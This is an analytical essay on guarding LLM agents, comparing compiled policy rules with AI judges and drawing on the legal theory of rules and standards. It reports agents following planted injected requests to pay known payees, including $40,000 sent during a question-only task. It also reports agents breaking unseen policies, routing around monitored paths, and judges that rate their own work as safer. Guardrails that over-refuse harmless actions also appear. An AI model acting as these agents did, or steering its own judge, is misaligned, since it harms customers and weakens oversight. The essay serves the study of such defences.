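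Those checks don't detect a workable rule that has the wrong meaning. A third policy, for a phone company, required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company wants to send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the conversations that had gone well.

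A rule that never blocks anything can go unnoticed for a long time because it doesn't produce complaints, as a rule that blocks too much would. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a wrong assumption about the available facts can produce a rule that never matches and raises no error. In Yu and colleagues' work on the office tasks, one rule looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients", so the rule never refused an email. In an early version of that gate, five of the six connections between rules and tools were inactive in this way. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with that version, compared with 7.3% with no gate.

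Handwritten rules can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues checked the calls their handwritten gates blocked against the correct solution to each task. The gate on cancellations was right in all 161 blocks, while a gate on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42.

### What nobody encodes, nobody measures

Yu and colleagues measured the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke the written policy. With the compiled rules' checks on, that share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Part of the airline drop came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the checks and 353 without them. Its task success did not fall, because a forbidden change to a booking usually makes the task fail anyway.

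These rates cover only the clauses that Yu and colleagues wrote into a separate checking program, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. The gate's rules came from a translation of the policies that proposed candidate rules for only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. If neither the gate nor the checker covers a clause, the agent can break it without the violation being blocked or counted.

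The retail checker at first had nine rules, and it counted 3.3% of changes made under the gate as violations. An audit then found that it had failed to flag a refund to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added two rules to the checker, and the rate rose to 6.9%, although the gate and the agent's behaviour had not changed. Of the 40 violations in the new count, 21 fall under the two added rules, which the gate had never encoded.

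Comparing the gate with the checker also misses any error they share. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Both programs treated the upgrades as violations, so the comparison could not reveal the false refusals.

Mondl and colleagues found a wider gap in tests of an agent for medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of a policy's 88 rules and reported that 0% of runs were unsafe. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate more of the policy, then replayed the same 300 runs through the larger set of rules, which would have blocked 55.7% of them. Some of those blocks are probably mistakes, because the tasks were ordinary and the larger set would have stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Even so, the earlier 0% measures violations of only the 23 hand-coded rules.

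Omissions like these are avoidable. The translation step in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* starts by numbering every requirement in the text, so that someone can check that each has a rule. In *VIGIL* (2026), the translating model writes "Unsupported" next to any clause it cannot connect to available facts, which gives an operator a list of clauses that need a person, more data or another kind of check.

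### Facts the gate cannot see

Other violations get past a correctly encoded rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The reference sheet covers pay levels, and only HR and management may see it. HR had put it in the folder temporarily. Neither the file's name nor the user's request indicates that access is restricted.

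Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this sort and 60 harmless ones. In some risky cases, the agent writes to a lawyer who no longer works for the company, or deletes an email thread relevant to an ongoing legal dispute. In others, it reads a confidential report and later uses it in a summary for an outside partner. They tested five models as agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, with no attacker involved.

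Wu and Gong then ran two sets of fixed checks over the recorded actions. The first set searched only the visible content, for things such as dollar amounts and the word "salary", and caught 40% of the violations. This low rate is unsurprising, because they designed the cases so that the deciding facts would not appear in the text. The second set could look up each person's role and each document's permitted audience. It caught 267 of 304 violations (88%), with five false alarms, and classified 93% of runs correctly.

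Both sets of checks were fixed rules, and they caught more than twice as much when given the facts. An AI judge would need those facts too, because with only the folder listing it would have to guess about the reference sheet.

The better-informed checks missed 37 violations. Of these, 24 came from the risky cases, and in ten of those the system had asked for clarification instead of blocking. The other 13, which are small examples of novel harms, came from cases that Wu and Gong had designed to be harmless. Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the checks and had every relevant fact on file, but they did not foresee the improper things the agents would do.

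A real company's records will also have gaps. In a further test, Wu and Gong started with checks that caught every designed violation, then deleted records of people and documents at random. With 90% of the records left, the checks caught 87% of violations on average, and with half left they caught 52%. Some facts mattered much more than others, and removing the labels that distinguish internal from external people and documents cut the share caught to 40%.

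A gate may also be unable to detect the action itself. Zheng and colleagues tested their operating-system gate on 361 tasks that called for an unsafe action, using rules that a model wrote from each task's description. Without the gate, the agent took the unsafe action in 106 tasks. The gate stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, or changes inside another service, such as a database. For the changes inside other services, the model had written a suitable rule, but the agent reached the same result by a route the gate did not monitor.

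### The bill-paying agent again

The banking results also include harmful payments that complied with the payee rule. Yu and colleagues' gate refused every attempt to pay an attacker. But in 8 of 288 runs under attack, the agent responded to the planted request by paying someone the customer had paid before, and the gate allowed it. With a different model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. Those payments came to $41,250, of which $40,000 was sent during a task in which the customer had only asked a question.

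Under the one-line policy, a payment like this satisfies the rule's words but defeats its purpose, like the $500 for the former landlord. But Yu and colleagues tested a longer policy that also forbade any change the customer's messages did not ask for, and these payments broke that clause. The gate missed them because the code counted every payment to a known payee as one the customer had requested. So this harm was foreseen, but the rule against it was badly encoded. Yu and colleagues say the fix is a condition that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested it.

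The gate also made the opposite mistake, refusing three payments in 48 runs without any attack. Two were for the genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and the third was a refund that the agent had misdirected.

Both mistakes happen because the rule tests whether the account appears in the customer's messages or payment history, while its purpose is to allow the payments the customer wants. An account that passes the test is usually one the customer wants to pay, but a new biller's account fails it and a former landlord's still passes. Lawyers call such a rule both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Changing where the gate looks for the account only exchanges one mistake for the other. If the gate accepted account numbers from documents, it would pay the genuine bill but also a forged one. If it ignored the payment history, it would stop the misdirected payments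 but also refuse the rent whenever the customer didn't type in the landlord's account number.

The two mistakes are not equally harmful. The longer policy requires the agent to show the customer any account number that it found only in a document. She can compare the number with her paper bill and type it in, which makes the biller a payee she has named. The benchmark counts the refusal as a failed task because its simulated customer gives one instruction and never replies. A real customer would lose a minute, whereas she might never recover $40,000 sent to the wrong person. For payments, it makes sense to keep the strict rule about recipients, add the missing condition about requests, and accept some questions. With the same approach on the Slack tasks, the agent would ask about nearly every link it opened.

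## Whether AI judges catch what rules miss

Rules about payments would miss an email that sends the customer's bank statements to a stranger. An AI judge could stop the bill-paying agent from sending it, but only if four conditions hold.

The policy has to contain a standard that covers the harm. A judge that follows the one-line policy about payees should allow the email, because it isn't a payment. If the judge blocks the email anyway, it is enforcing a rule the operator never wrote, and an auditor has no clause to check the verdict against. If the policy also says "do nothing with the customer's data that she would object to", the policy covers the email even though its author never thought of bank statements.

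The judge also needs the relevant facts, such as whether the recipient is a stranger or the customer's accountant. It has to recognise the harm even in a form that may be new to it. And it must not let the agent, or an attacker who plants text for it to read, steer its verdict.

### Rules and judges on the same cases

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) made a fair comparison between two rule gates and an AI judge by giving them the same facts about 16 tools that an agent might install. Eight tools were harmless. The other eight were malicious versions of real tools with innocent descriptions, such as a PDF converter that also sends the document's contents to someone else. One rule gate used logical rules, and the other used code that adds up risk scores. The AI judge ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

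Adding facts about what each tool did in a test run changed the results far more than the choice of evaluator did. With only the descriptions, the judge rejected none of the malicious tools, though it attached a warning to five. The logical rules rejected five of the malicious tools, but also five of the harmless ones. With the test-run facts included, all three evaluators rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones.

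Ravindran and Deochake then wrote 20 scenarios about using tools during a task. In some, each step is harmless but the combination isn't, such as reading customer records from a database and then updating a project page on an outside service. All three evaluators got all 20 right. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the rules and the scenarios together, so this mostly confirms that the rules work as intended. It can't show how any evaluator handles a harm the authors didn't anticipate.

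They also tested both systems with some guidance removed, which is closer to a policy with gaps. Without its rules about combinations, the risk-scoring code missed four harmful scenarios and raised no false alarms. The judge lost more guidance, including all its explicit rules and a table of risky combinations. It missed only one harmful scenario but blocked four harmless ones. The reported scores imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios were harmful, so the judge blocked 17 in total and was right 75% of the time. Blocking everything would have been right 70% of the time. The judge covered most of the gap in its instructions, but mainly by blocking nearly everything.

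Yang compared AgentTrust's 170 rules with five judges on two sets of agent actions. One set has 630 actions of the kinds the rules were written for. The other has 189 actions that Yang assembled independently of the rules. A second person relabelled these 189 without seeing the first labels. The rules and each judge could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. In the table, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, and a miss is a dangerous action allowed with or without a warning.

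| Evaluator | Familiar: correct | Familiar: false alarms | Familiar: misses | New: correct | New: false alarms | New: misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus an extra cloud pack | – | – | – | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
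| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 19.7% | 1.7% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek | 87.1% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

On familiar actions, the rules gave the correct verdict more often than any judge. On new actions, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous ones, while no judge missed more than 12%. The judges also caught some familiar dangers that the rules had missed. When Yang let Sonnet 4.6 make the rules' verdicts stricter only if it was confident, misses on the familiar set fell from 6.1% to 0.9% with no increase in false alarms.

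The size of the gap depends on the kind of action. Some attacks contain telltale text, such as a command that gives an outsider control of the machine. In the category closest to this, the rules with the extra pack reached 77% and Opus 4.8 reached 82%. Other attacks use commands that look routine. For example, an agent may upload a file to the company's approved storage, which could be harmful depending on what the file contains and where it ends up. For database actions, the rules scored 29% and Opus 4.8 scored 86%.

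Yang argues that writing more rules cannot close this second gap. The extra rule pack, written with the types of threat in mind, raised accuracy on cloud credentials from 40% to 70% but did not change it in three other categories, including database actions. Yang also points out that an engineer who reads a stored password to fix a fault may type the same command as a thief, so no check based only on the command can distinguish them.

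But the same is true of a judge that sees only the command. If a judge did distinguish two such actions, its input must have contained some difference between them, such as the destination of the data, and a rule could have tested for it. So the result doesn't prove that rules can't cover these harms. It does suggest that a judge can use a telling detail that nobody listed in advance, which is most of what we want from a judge when the harm is novel.

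### False alarms

Some judges in Yang's test caught more dangerous actions because they flagged more actions overall. GPT-5.5 missed only 1.7% of dangerous actions on the familiar set, but it raised false alarms on nearly a fifth of the harmless ones. On the new set, DeepSeek raised more false alarms than the rules did. The Claude models had false-alarm rates of 1.7% or less on both sets. However, the percentages imply that the new set has only 58 harmless actions. A judge that raised no false alarms on 58 actions could still raise them on 5% of harmless actions in wider use, which would matter a great deal for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

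Yang also reports that no judge blocked a harmless action outright in any of the tests, so these false alarms led only to a warning or a wait for human review.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, measured how many harmless tasks an agent finished when a guardrail checked its actions. Jev-Guard is a small model that reads the policy and gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Of 64 tasks, the agent finished 51 with Jev-Guard and 57 with a conventional AI judge, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev-Guard refused 25 actions and the judge refused three, but the judge took 4.8 seconds per task, compared with 1.3 for Jev-Guard. Hu and colleagues also ran 64 attacks, but these don't show whether either guardrail stops attacks, because none succeeded even when the agent had no guardrail.

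### Familiar danger and changed policies

A trained classifier can give the same verdict every time and still be useless outside the categories it learned. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several image classifiers on sets of pictures, each set showing one kind of harm. A nudity detector scored zero on weapons, cigarettes and violence because it has no label for them.

SafeVision takes a written policy as input along with each image. Xu and colleagues gave it definitions of eight categories that they describe as absent from its training data, with four written examples and no pictures. It did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other guardrail models trained specifically for safety. A smaller version of SafeVision kept sorting the images into its old categories, even when given the new definitions.

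Some of the eight categories, such as guns and cocaine, are not entirely new, because the training data had a category called "Weapons_Substance_Abuse". The model may have been recognising harms it was trained on under a different name.

Recognising a gun in a picture is a different skill from judging whether a policy allows the picture. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of an old revolver in a museum display. The policy expressly allowed weapons shown for historical or educational purposes, but a guardrail model called QwenGuard still marked the picture unsafe on the grounds that it showed a firearm. In another test, Piao and colleagues trained a model on a policy under which every image is safe, and the model then classified every image as safe under four stricter policies as well.

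*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench to separate the two skills. It pairs each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of policies, and nearly every image is allowed under some and forbidden under others. A picture of a naked body, for example, might be allowed on a medical education site and forbidden on a family one. A model that reacts only to the image must therefore get some cases wrong.

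Ordinary scores can hide this failure. F1, a common score, combines the share of violations a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the cases are violations, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 out of 100. On one half of the benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 66, although it judged exactly half the cases correctly. Song and colleagues therefore added a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model's verdict on an image changes correctly with the policy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 2 on this measure.

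The other half of the benchmark uses 12 policies that Song and colleagues kept out of their own model's training. On these, the policy shift score was 1 for Llama Guard 4, a guardrail model from Meta, 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48 for GPT-5.4 and 56 for Gemini 3 Flash. Their model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, scored 70. But its accuracy on individual cases fell from 86% on the kinds of policy it was trained on to 70% on the new ones, while Gemini got 78% on the new ones without that training. Human reviewers got 90%.

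Reasoning before answering raised one Qwen model's average policy shift score from 19 to 30, but it also increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any in this test and probably follow changed policies better.

Guardrails for agents show the same tradeoff between specialization and flexibility. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether they can tell when an agent's recorded actions break a stated policy. PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist model, reached an F1 of 88, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 82. On a different benchmark of long agent recordings, PolicyGuard-4B scored only 7, while GPT-5.2 scored 67.

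Pham and colleagues trained a very small model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, including a chat and an agent's log. Its F1 on PolicyGuardBench rose from 4 to 65. They attribute the gain to the model's handling of unfamiliar formats and do not claim that it would work on entirely new policies or kinds of harm. An F1 of 65 is also low enough that much of it could come from flagging too many cases.

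Hu and colleagues ran a more direct test of a model that reads the policy when it decides. They froze Jev-Guard, edited the rules it was given, and chose 30 actions whose correct verdict changed with the edit. Jev-Guard outputs a label, such as "compliant", and a separate classification of safe or unsafe. The label was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 actions. When they cut the limit on keeping data from 90 days to 30, the label stayed at "compliant" for all six actions that now broke it. The safe-or-unsafe classification was right for all 30, but it also marked as unsafe six actions that kept data for 14 days, which was within the limit.

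Jev-Guard did worst when a policy edit introduced a new distinction. Hu and colleagues split one category so that reading a file of passwords had its own label. Jev-Guard labeled this action "Benign workspace action", and it failed on all four actions that needed the new labels. It has only two billion parameters, so a large judge would probably do better, but an operator who edits a policy should still test whether the verdicts change with it.

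Which skill matters more depends on the harm. A judge with a good general sense of danger would probably stop the emailed bank statements even under a loosely worded policy. It is less likely to stop an action that only this operator would consider harmful, such as a clinic's agent sending an appointment reminder to an address the patient shares with her family.

### When the judge resembles the agent

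Neither direct comparison tested whether an attacker could manipulate the judge. Ravindran and Deochake assume that a malicious tool can't tamper with the evaluation, and Yang assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the guardrail. Attackers can manipulate some trained classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that adding optimised strings to harmful requests lowered one classifier's risk score to about 0.01, the same range as for safe requests.

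A judge can also go wrong without an attacker if it is the same model as the agent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. They presented each action both as something a user had pasted into a new conversation and as something the model had just produced. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, the agent had followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the code, and the model was five times more likely to approve the result when the result appeared as the model's own work.

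The bias was greatest when the work was bad. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a working code change above a broken one 99% of the time. When a model rated its own change in the same response that produced it, this fell to 89%. Merely telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, so an operator can avoid much of it by having the judge rate the code in a fresh conversation.

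The effect was also much weaker for code that another model had written. Developers usually test judges on a fixed set of examples that the judge mostly didn't produce, so a judge may perform better in testing than when it reviews its own actions.

A fresh conversation doesn't help if the agent and the judge have the same blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models grading other models' answers to test questions tended to pass a wrong answer when they would have given it themselves, and were especially lenient toward models from their own company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

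The harmful actions that reach a guardrail aren't a random sample of harms. If an agent pays a forged bill because it believes the bill is real, a judge similar to the agent is likely to be fooled too. A judge's score on a general collection of harms may overstate how many of the agent's honest mistakes it will catch. A rule about payees applies regardless of how convincing the bill looks.

Using a judge from a different provider may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers share about as many mistakes as judges from the same provider, at least when choosing between two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much independent information as two would have. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

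### Testing for harms that nobody foresaw

A benchmark can't contain a harm that its authors didn't think of. The tests of new categories and changed policies have a further limit, because the model is given a definition that somebody has already written. They measure how quickly an operator can extend a guardrail to a harm that someone has noticed, which is valuable but doesn't show whether the guardrail would catch a novel one.

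Yang's set of 189 actions comes closer, because the rules had not been written for those actions. But most of the attacks in such a set, even if new to the people who wrote the rules, are of kinds that security engineers have written about for years, and the judges were probably trained on that writing. The results are good evidence that a judge can make up for one rule writer's limited experience, but much weaker evidence that it can catch harms nobody has described yet.

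Dated cases offer a better test, because a researcher can build a detector from the early cases and test it on attacks that people invented later. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and 19,650 ordinary requests, all from February to December 2023. Most other jailbreak collections have no dates.

This works only if the dates are real. The 2026 study of shift detection also includes a test it calls temporal, in which real jailbreaks start to appear partway through a stream of requests. But the study acknowledges that it doesn't use the dates of the jailbreaks, which may be older than the classifier's training data.

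An operator could run a similar test on incidents. It would use the rules, the written policy and the judge as they stood on some date, and test them on incidents discovered afterwards, mixed with ordinary actions from the same period to count false alarms. The judge's training data would have to end before that date, since later data might include reports of the incidents. The logs would need to include all the information available to the guardrail at the time. Even then, the test would leave out any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

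Another option is to let agents work freely on ordinary tasks and have people review what they did. Wu and Gong found 13 violations this way in cases they had designed to be harmless. These are a better sample of unforeseen violations than any they could have written on purpose, but 13 is too few to show whether a judge would have caught more of them than the rules did.

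## The legal theory of rules and standards

The bill-paying agent's payee rule blocked a genuine bill and allowed payments nobody had asked for. Legal theorists have argued for decades about rules that fail in these ways. They often use an example from the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a hypothetical rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

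The legal theorist Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the reply of Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, so the case seems to belong to the rule's core, yet applying the rule to a monument seems odd. If the purpose is to keep walkers safe, the rule is over-inclusive because it bars a truck that can't run anyone over, and under-inclusive because it allows a galloping horse.

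Writing a rule as code removes doubt about what its words cover, but it doesn't make the rule fit its purpose. To enforce the park rule, a rule gate needs a definition of a vehicle, such as anything with a motor. That definition settles whether electric wheelchairs count as vehicles, even if whoever wrote it never thought of them. But the truck on its pedestal has a motor too, so the gate still blocks it. In the bill-paying policy, a better definition could settle whether a customer who points to a bill has "named" the biller. But no definition of "paid before" will stop an unwanted payment to her former landlord, whom she has paid before.

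A decision-maker who considers a rule's purpose can deal with both problems, but their verdicts are harder to predict. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes a visitor who arrives at the park by scooter. The visitor decides the sign is about dangerous vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, rides in, and gets a fine from a police officer who takes the sign literally.

### Why follow a rule that misfires

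Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), describes rules as entrenched generalizations. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, rests on a generalization about when people become responsible enough to drive. An official who would give a licence to a 15-year-old who drives well is treating the age as a rule of thumb. Treating it as a rule means refusing her, even though the refusal does nothing for road safety. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it in cases like hers.

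By this definition, a rule gate always applies rules, because its code contains the generalization but not the purpose behind it. An AI judge may instead treat even a precise rule as a rule of thumb. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some language models, much like people, responded to both the text and the purpose of a rule when deciding whether someone had broken it.

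One of Schauer's reasons for following a rule even when it gives the wrong result is that people also make mistakes about when to depart from it. Suppose a rule is wrong in six cases out of a thousand. An official who is allowed to make exceptions corrects five of the six but also makes nine bad exceptions, for a total of ten mistakes. The totals of six and ten come from Schauer's example. Anyone shown one of the corrected cases will think that allowing exceptions is a good idea. Schauer compares this to seeing one throw of double six and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

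Both the number and the severity of the mistakes matter, and Schauer accepts that the comparison can favour the official, depending on who would make the exceptions and in what setting. Yang's rules did better than the AI judges on familiar actions and worse on new ones, so the better choice between rules and judges can depend on the kind of action, even for the same agent.

Schauer's other reason is that the person applying a rule may not have the authority to revise it. The surveillance law he discusses requires police to get a court order before they listen in on someone, except in certain emergencies. An officer might judge, perhaps correctly, that listening in without an order would stop a dangerous criminal in a case that none of the exceptions covers. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer add an exception. Similarly, he thinks Congress should not rewrite the US Constitution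 on its own, even if the changes would improve it.

As AI judges make fewer mistakes, the argument from error weakens, but the argument from authority does not. A customer who tells her agent never to pay strangers has decided the matter, so a judge that allows an exception overrules her, even if the exception is sensible.

The direction of an exception also matters. Under a "No dogs allowed" rule, a restaurant might admit a guide dog, which narrows the rule, or turn away a bear, which broadens it. Schauer observes that officials seem to claim more power when they broaden a prohibition than when they narrow it, but he adds that this depends on which mistakes are worse. For payments, wrong approvals cost far more than wrong refusals, so an operator probably has more to fear from a judge that narrows a prohibition than from one that broadens it.

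### Sunstein's case against rules

Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, set out the case against rules in *Problems with Rules* (1995). Rules fit some cases badly from the start, and more as circumstances change. People can adjust their conduct to stay just outside a rule. Someone whose case is different gets no chance to argue that the rule shouldn't apply. And when a rule gives intolerable results, officials often stop applying it without admitting that they are using discretion. For example, a police officer who ignores anyone driving less than ten miles per hour over the limit is enforcing a higher, unpublished limit. Similarly, developers switch off guardrail policies that block too much, as Mondl and colleagues found in field tests.

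Sunstein did not want officials to decide every case afresh either. He described several forms that lie between a strict rule and unlimited discretion. Applied to payments to an unfamiliar account, they might look like this:

- **A presumption:** The guardrail refuses the payment unless there is strong evidence that the account belongs to a company the customer uses.
- **Factors:** The guardrail considers the amount, where the agent found the account number and whether the customer was expecting a bill, with no fixed weight for any of them.
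- **A rule with excuses:** The agent must not pay unfamiliar accounts, but the operator accepts a breach in an emergency that nobody listed in advance, such as paying a plumber while the kitchen floods.
- **A privately adaptable rule:** The guardrail refuses every account that isn't on a list, and the customer can add accounts to the list herself.

A presumption is useful only if it is hard to overcome. Schauer thinks American law treats most of its rules as presumptions. Officials follow the rule unless they notice a very strong reason not to, and they take only a quick look for such reasons. If they could also decide in each case how much the rule should count, they could disregard it whenever they felt sure of themselves. Likewise, if an AI judge's policy lets it pay an unfamiliar account for any good reason, a well-forged bill will be enough to get it to pay.

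### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out in advance what to forbid. Standards usually cost more to apply, because the people subject to them and whoever decides the case have to work out what they require. A regulator that lists hazardous substances pays for the research once. If it only bans "hazardous" discharges, each factory and each court may have to do its own research.

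The drafting cost arises only once but the savings recur in every case, so a rule is worthwhile when its extra drafting cost is less than the saving per case multiplied by the number of cases. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) uses waste disposal as an example. Dry cleaners are numerous, small and much alike, so it makes sense to tell them exactly how to dispose of their fluids. If hardly anyone uses a substance, the regulator might write detailed instructions for a situation that never occurs.

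Suppose a bank is choosing between a rule and a standard for approving payments. The rule costs $5,000 more to draft but $0.50 less each time someone applies it, so it breaks even at 5,000 / 0.50 = 10,000 payments. If the bank expects 50,000 payments, the rule saves $25,000 in application costs, for a net gain of $20,000. If it expects 2,000, choosing the rule results in a net loss of $4,000.

This assumes that the rule and the standard make equally costly mistakes. If they don't, the bank has to adjust the saving per case. For example, if the rule gives a wrong verdict on 2% of payments and the average mistake costs $10, its errors cost $0.20 per payment. If the standard gives a wrong verdict on 1%, its errors cost $0.10. The rule then saves only $0.40 per payment overall.

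| Rule's errors, per payment | Standard's errors, per payment | Net saving from the rule, per payment | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 10,000 payments |
| $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 12,500 payments |
| $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.70 | about 7,143 payments |
| $0.60 | $0.10 | $0.00 | never |

Rare but large mistakes can outweigh all the other costs and savings. If one payment in 10,000 sends $40,000 to the wrong person, the average cost rises by $4, eight times what the rule saves on each application. An operator that has never seen such a mistake has little basis for estimating how often one will happen.

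Kaplow argues that rules can be more finely tuned than standards, contrary to a common assumption. Whoever applies a standard can consider anything relevant, but nobody spends unlimited effort on a small dispute, and a tax code makes far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to name the appropriate tax. He treats how much detail a law has and when that detail is settled as separate choices. An AI judge can probably consider more details per case than a jury with only an hour.

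In Kaplow's model, rules also improve behaviour. People can look up a rule before they act, so they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard they have to guess at. This benefit is smaller for guardrails. Most law punishes people afterwards, but a guardrail allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, as a licensing office does. Kaplow notes that for licences it matters less whether people learned the law in advance, because the decision itself controls what happens next. Rules for guardrails still save effort by deciding a whole class of cases at once. Predictability also has some value, since a developer who knows the rules can build an agent that runs into fewer refusals.

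### When drafting and judging both become cheap

AI has lowered both costs in Kaplow's model. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a model turned written policies into working rules for about three cents each. An AI judge can apply a standard in seconds, a task that used to require a person. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computing will produce "computable standards and dynamic rules".

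Lower costs don't necessarily favour either rules or standards. Suppose AI makes everything in the bank's example a hundred times cheaper, so the rule costs $50 more to draft than the standard and saves half a cent per payment. The rule still breaks even at 10,000 payments.

But making the guardrail cheaper to run doesn't reduce the cost of its mistakes. If the rule's errors cost ten cents more per payment than the standard's, the break-even point under the old prices rises from 10,000 payments to 12,500. Under the new prices, the rule never breaks even, because it saves only half a cent per payment while its errors add ten cents. If its errors instead cost ten cents less, it breaks even after about 476 payments. The bank should therefore spend most of its effort finding out which option's errors cost more.

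Drafting costs have also fallen less than the figure of three cents a rule suggests, because somebody still has to test whether each rule has the right meaning. Drafters also have to know what a rule should forbid before they can write it, and a model can help with that only if the harm resembles something already known.

Novel harms are hard to write rules for because there are few or no past cases to learn from. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a paper on copyright, observes that courts often rely on standards for new technology because its risks are uncertain, and that rules can quickly become obsolete. It also acknowledges that rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity. Administrative agencies face the same choice when they decide whether to issue a rule or proceed case by case.

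Kaplow is more sceptical about waiting. Legislators can revise a rule when they learn more, and the rule gives people guidance in the meantime. A court may learn very little by waiting for a dispute, since it sees only one case, and a study commissioned at the start could provide more information. An operator can similarly test an agent before release. But nobody can commission a study about emailed bank statements until someone realises that the agent might email them.

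Once a harm has occurred, a rule against it can become worth writing within hours, because attackers may repeat a successful trick thousands of times. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, since a court's decision in one case settles later ones like it. An operator could likewise turn an AI judge's verdict on a new trick into a condition in code. The standard is most valuable for the first few cases, before anyone has written that condition.

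### How people game rules and standards

People can easily follow the wording of a precise rule while defeating its purpose. In AWS's example policy, John may refund less than $500 at a time, so he can refund $800 by issuing two refunds of $400. If the company added a daily limit, he could spread the refunds over two days. Kaplow describes the same pattern in tax law, where people devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules and the rules grow more complicated in response. A standard such as "do not split a refund to avoid the limit" covers every version of the trick, as long as whoever applies it can see the earlier refunds.

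Kaplow adds that uncertainty may sometimes help against fraud, because people who can't predict the law find it harder to evade. That works if a failed attempt carries a penalty. A tax cheat who guesses wrong may pay a fine, but an attacker whose payment a guardrail blocks can often try again. If an AI judge blocks a forged bill on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, ten submissions give an attacker a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Unpredictable verdicts help this attacker unless the guardrail keeps track of refusals or limits attempts. A perfectly repeatable evaluator, whether a rule gate or a frozen judge, would block the identical bill all ten times, though the attacker could still vary the bill.

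Standards are open to a different kind of gaming. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that must decide how much capital banks should hold as a cushion against losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but only the banks know what it costs them. The regulator has to guess that cost if it sets a rule, but if it announces a standard such as "take due care", it can watch what banks do, infer their costs and then set a requirement.

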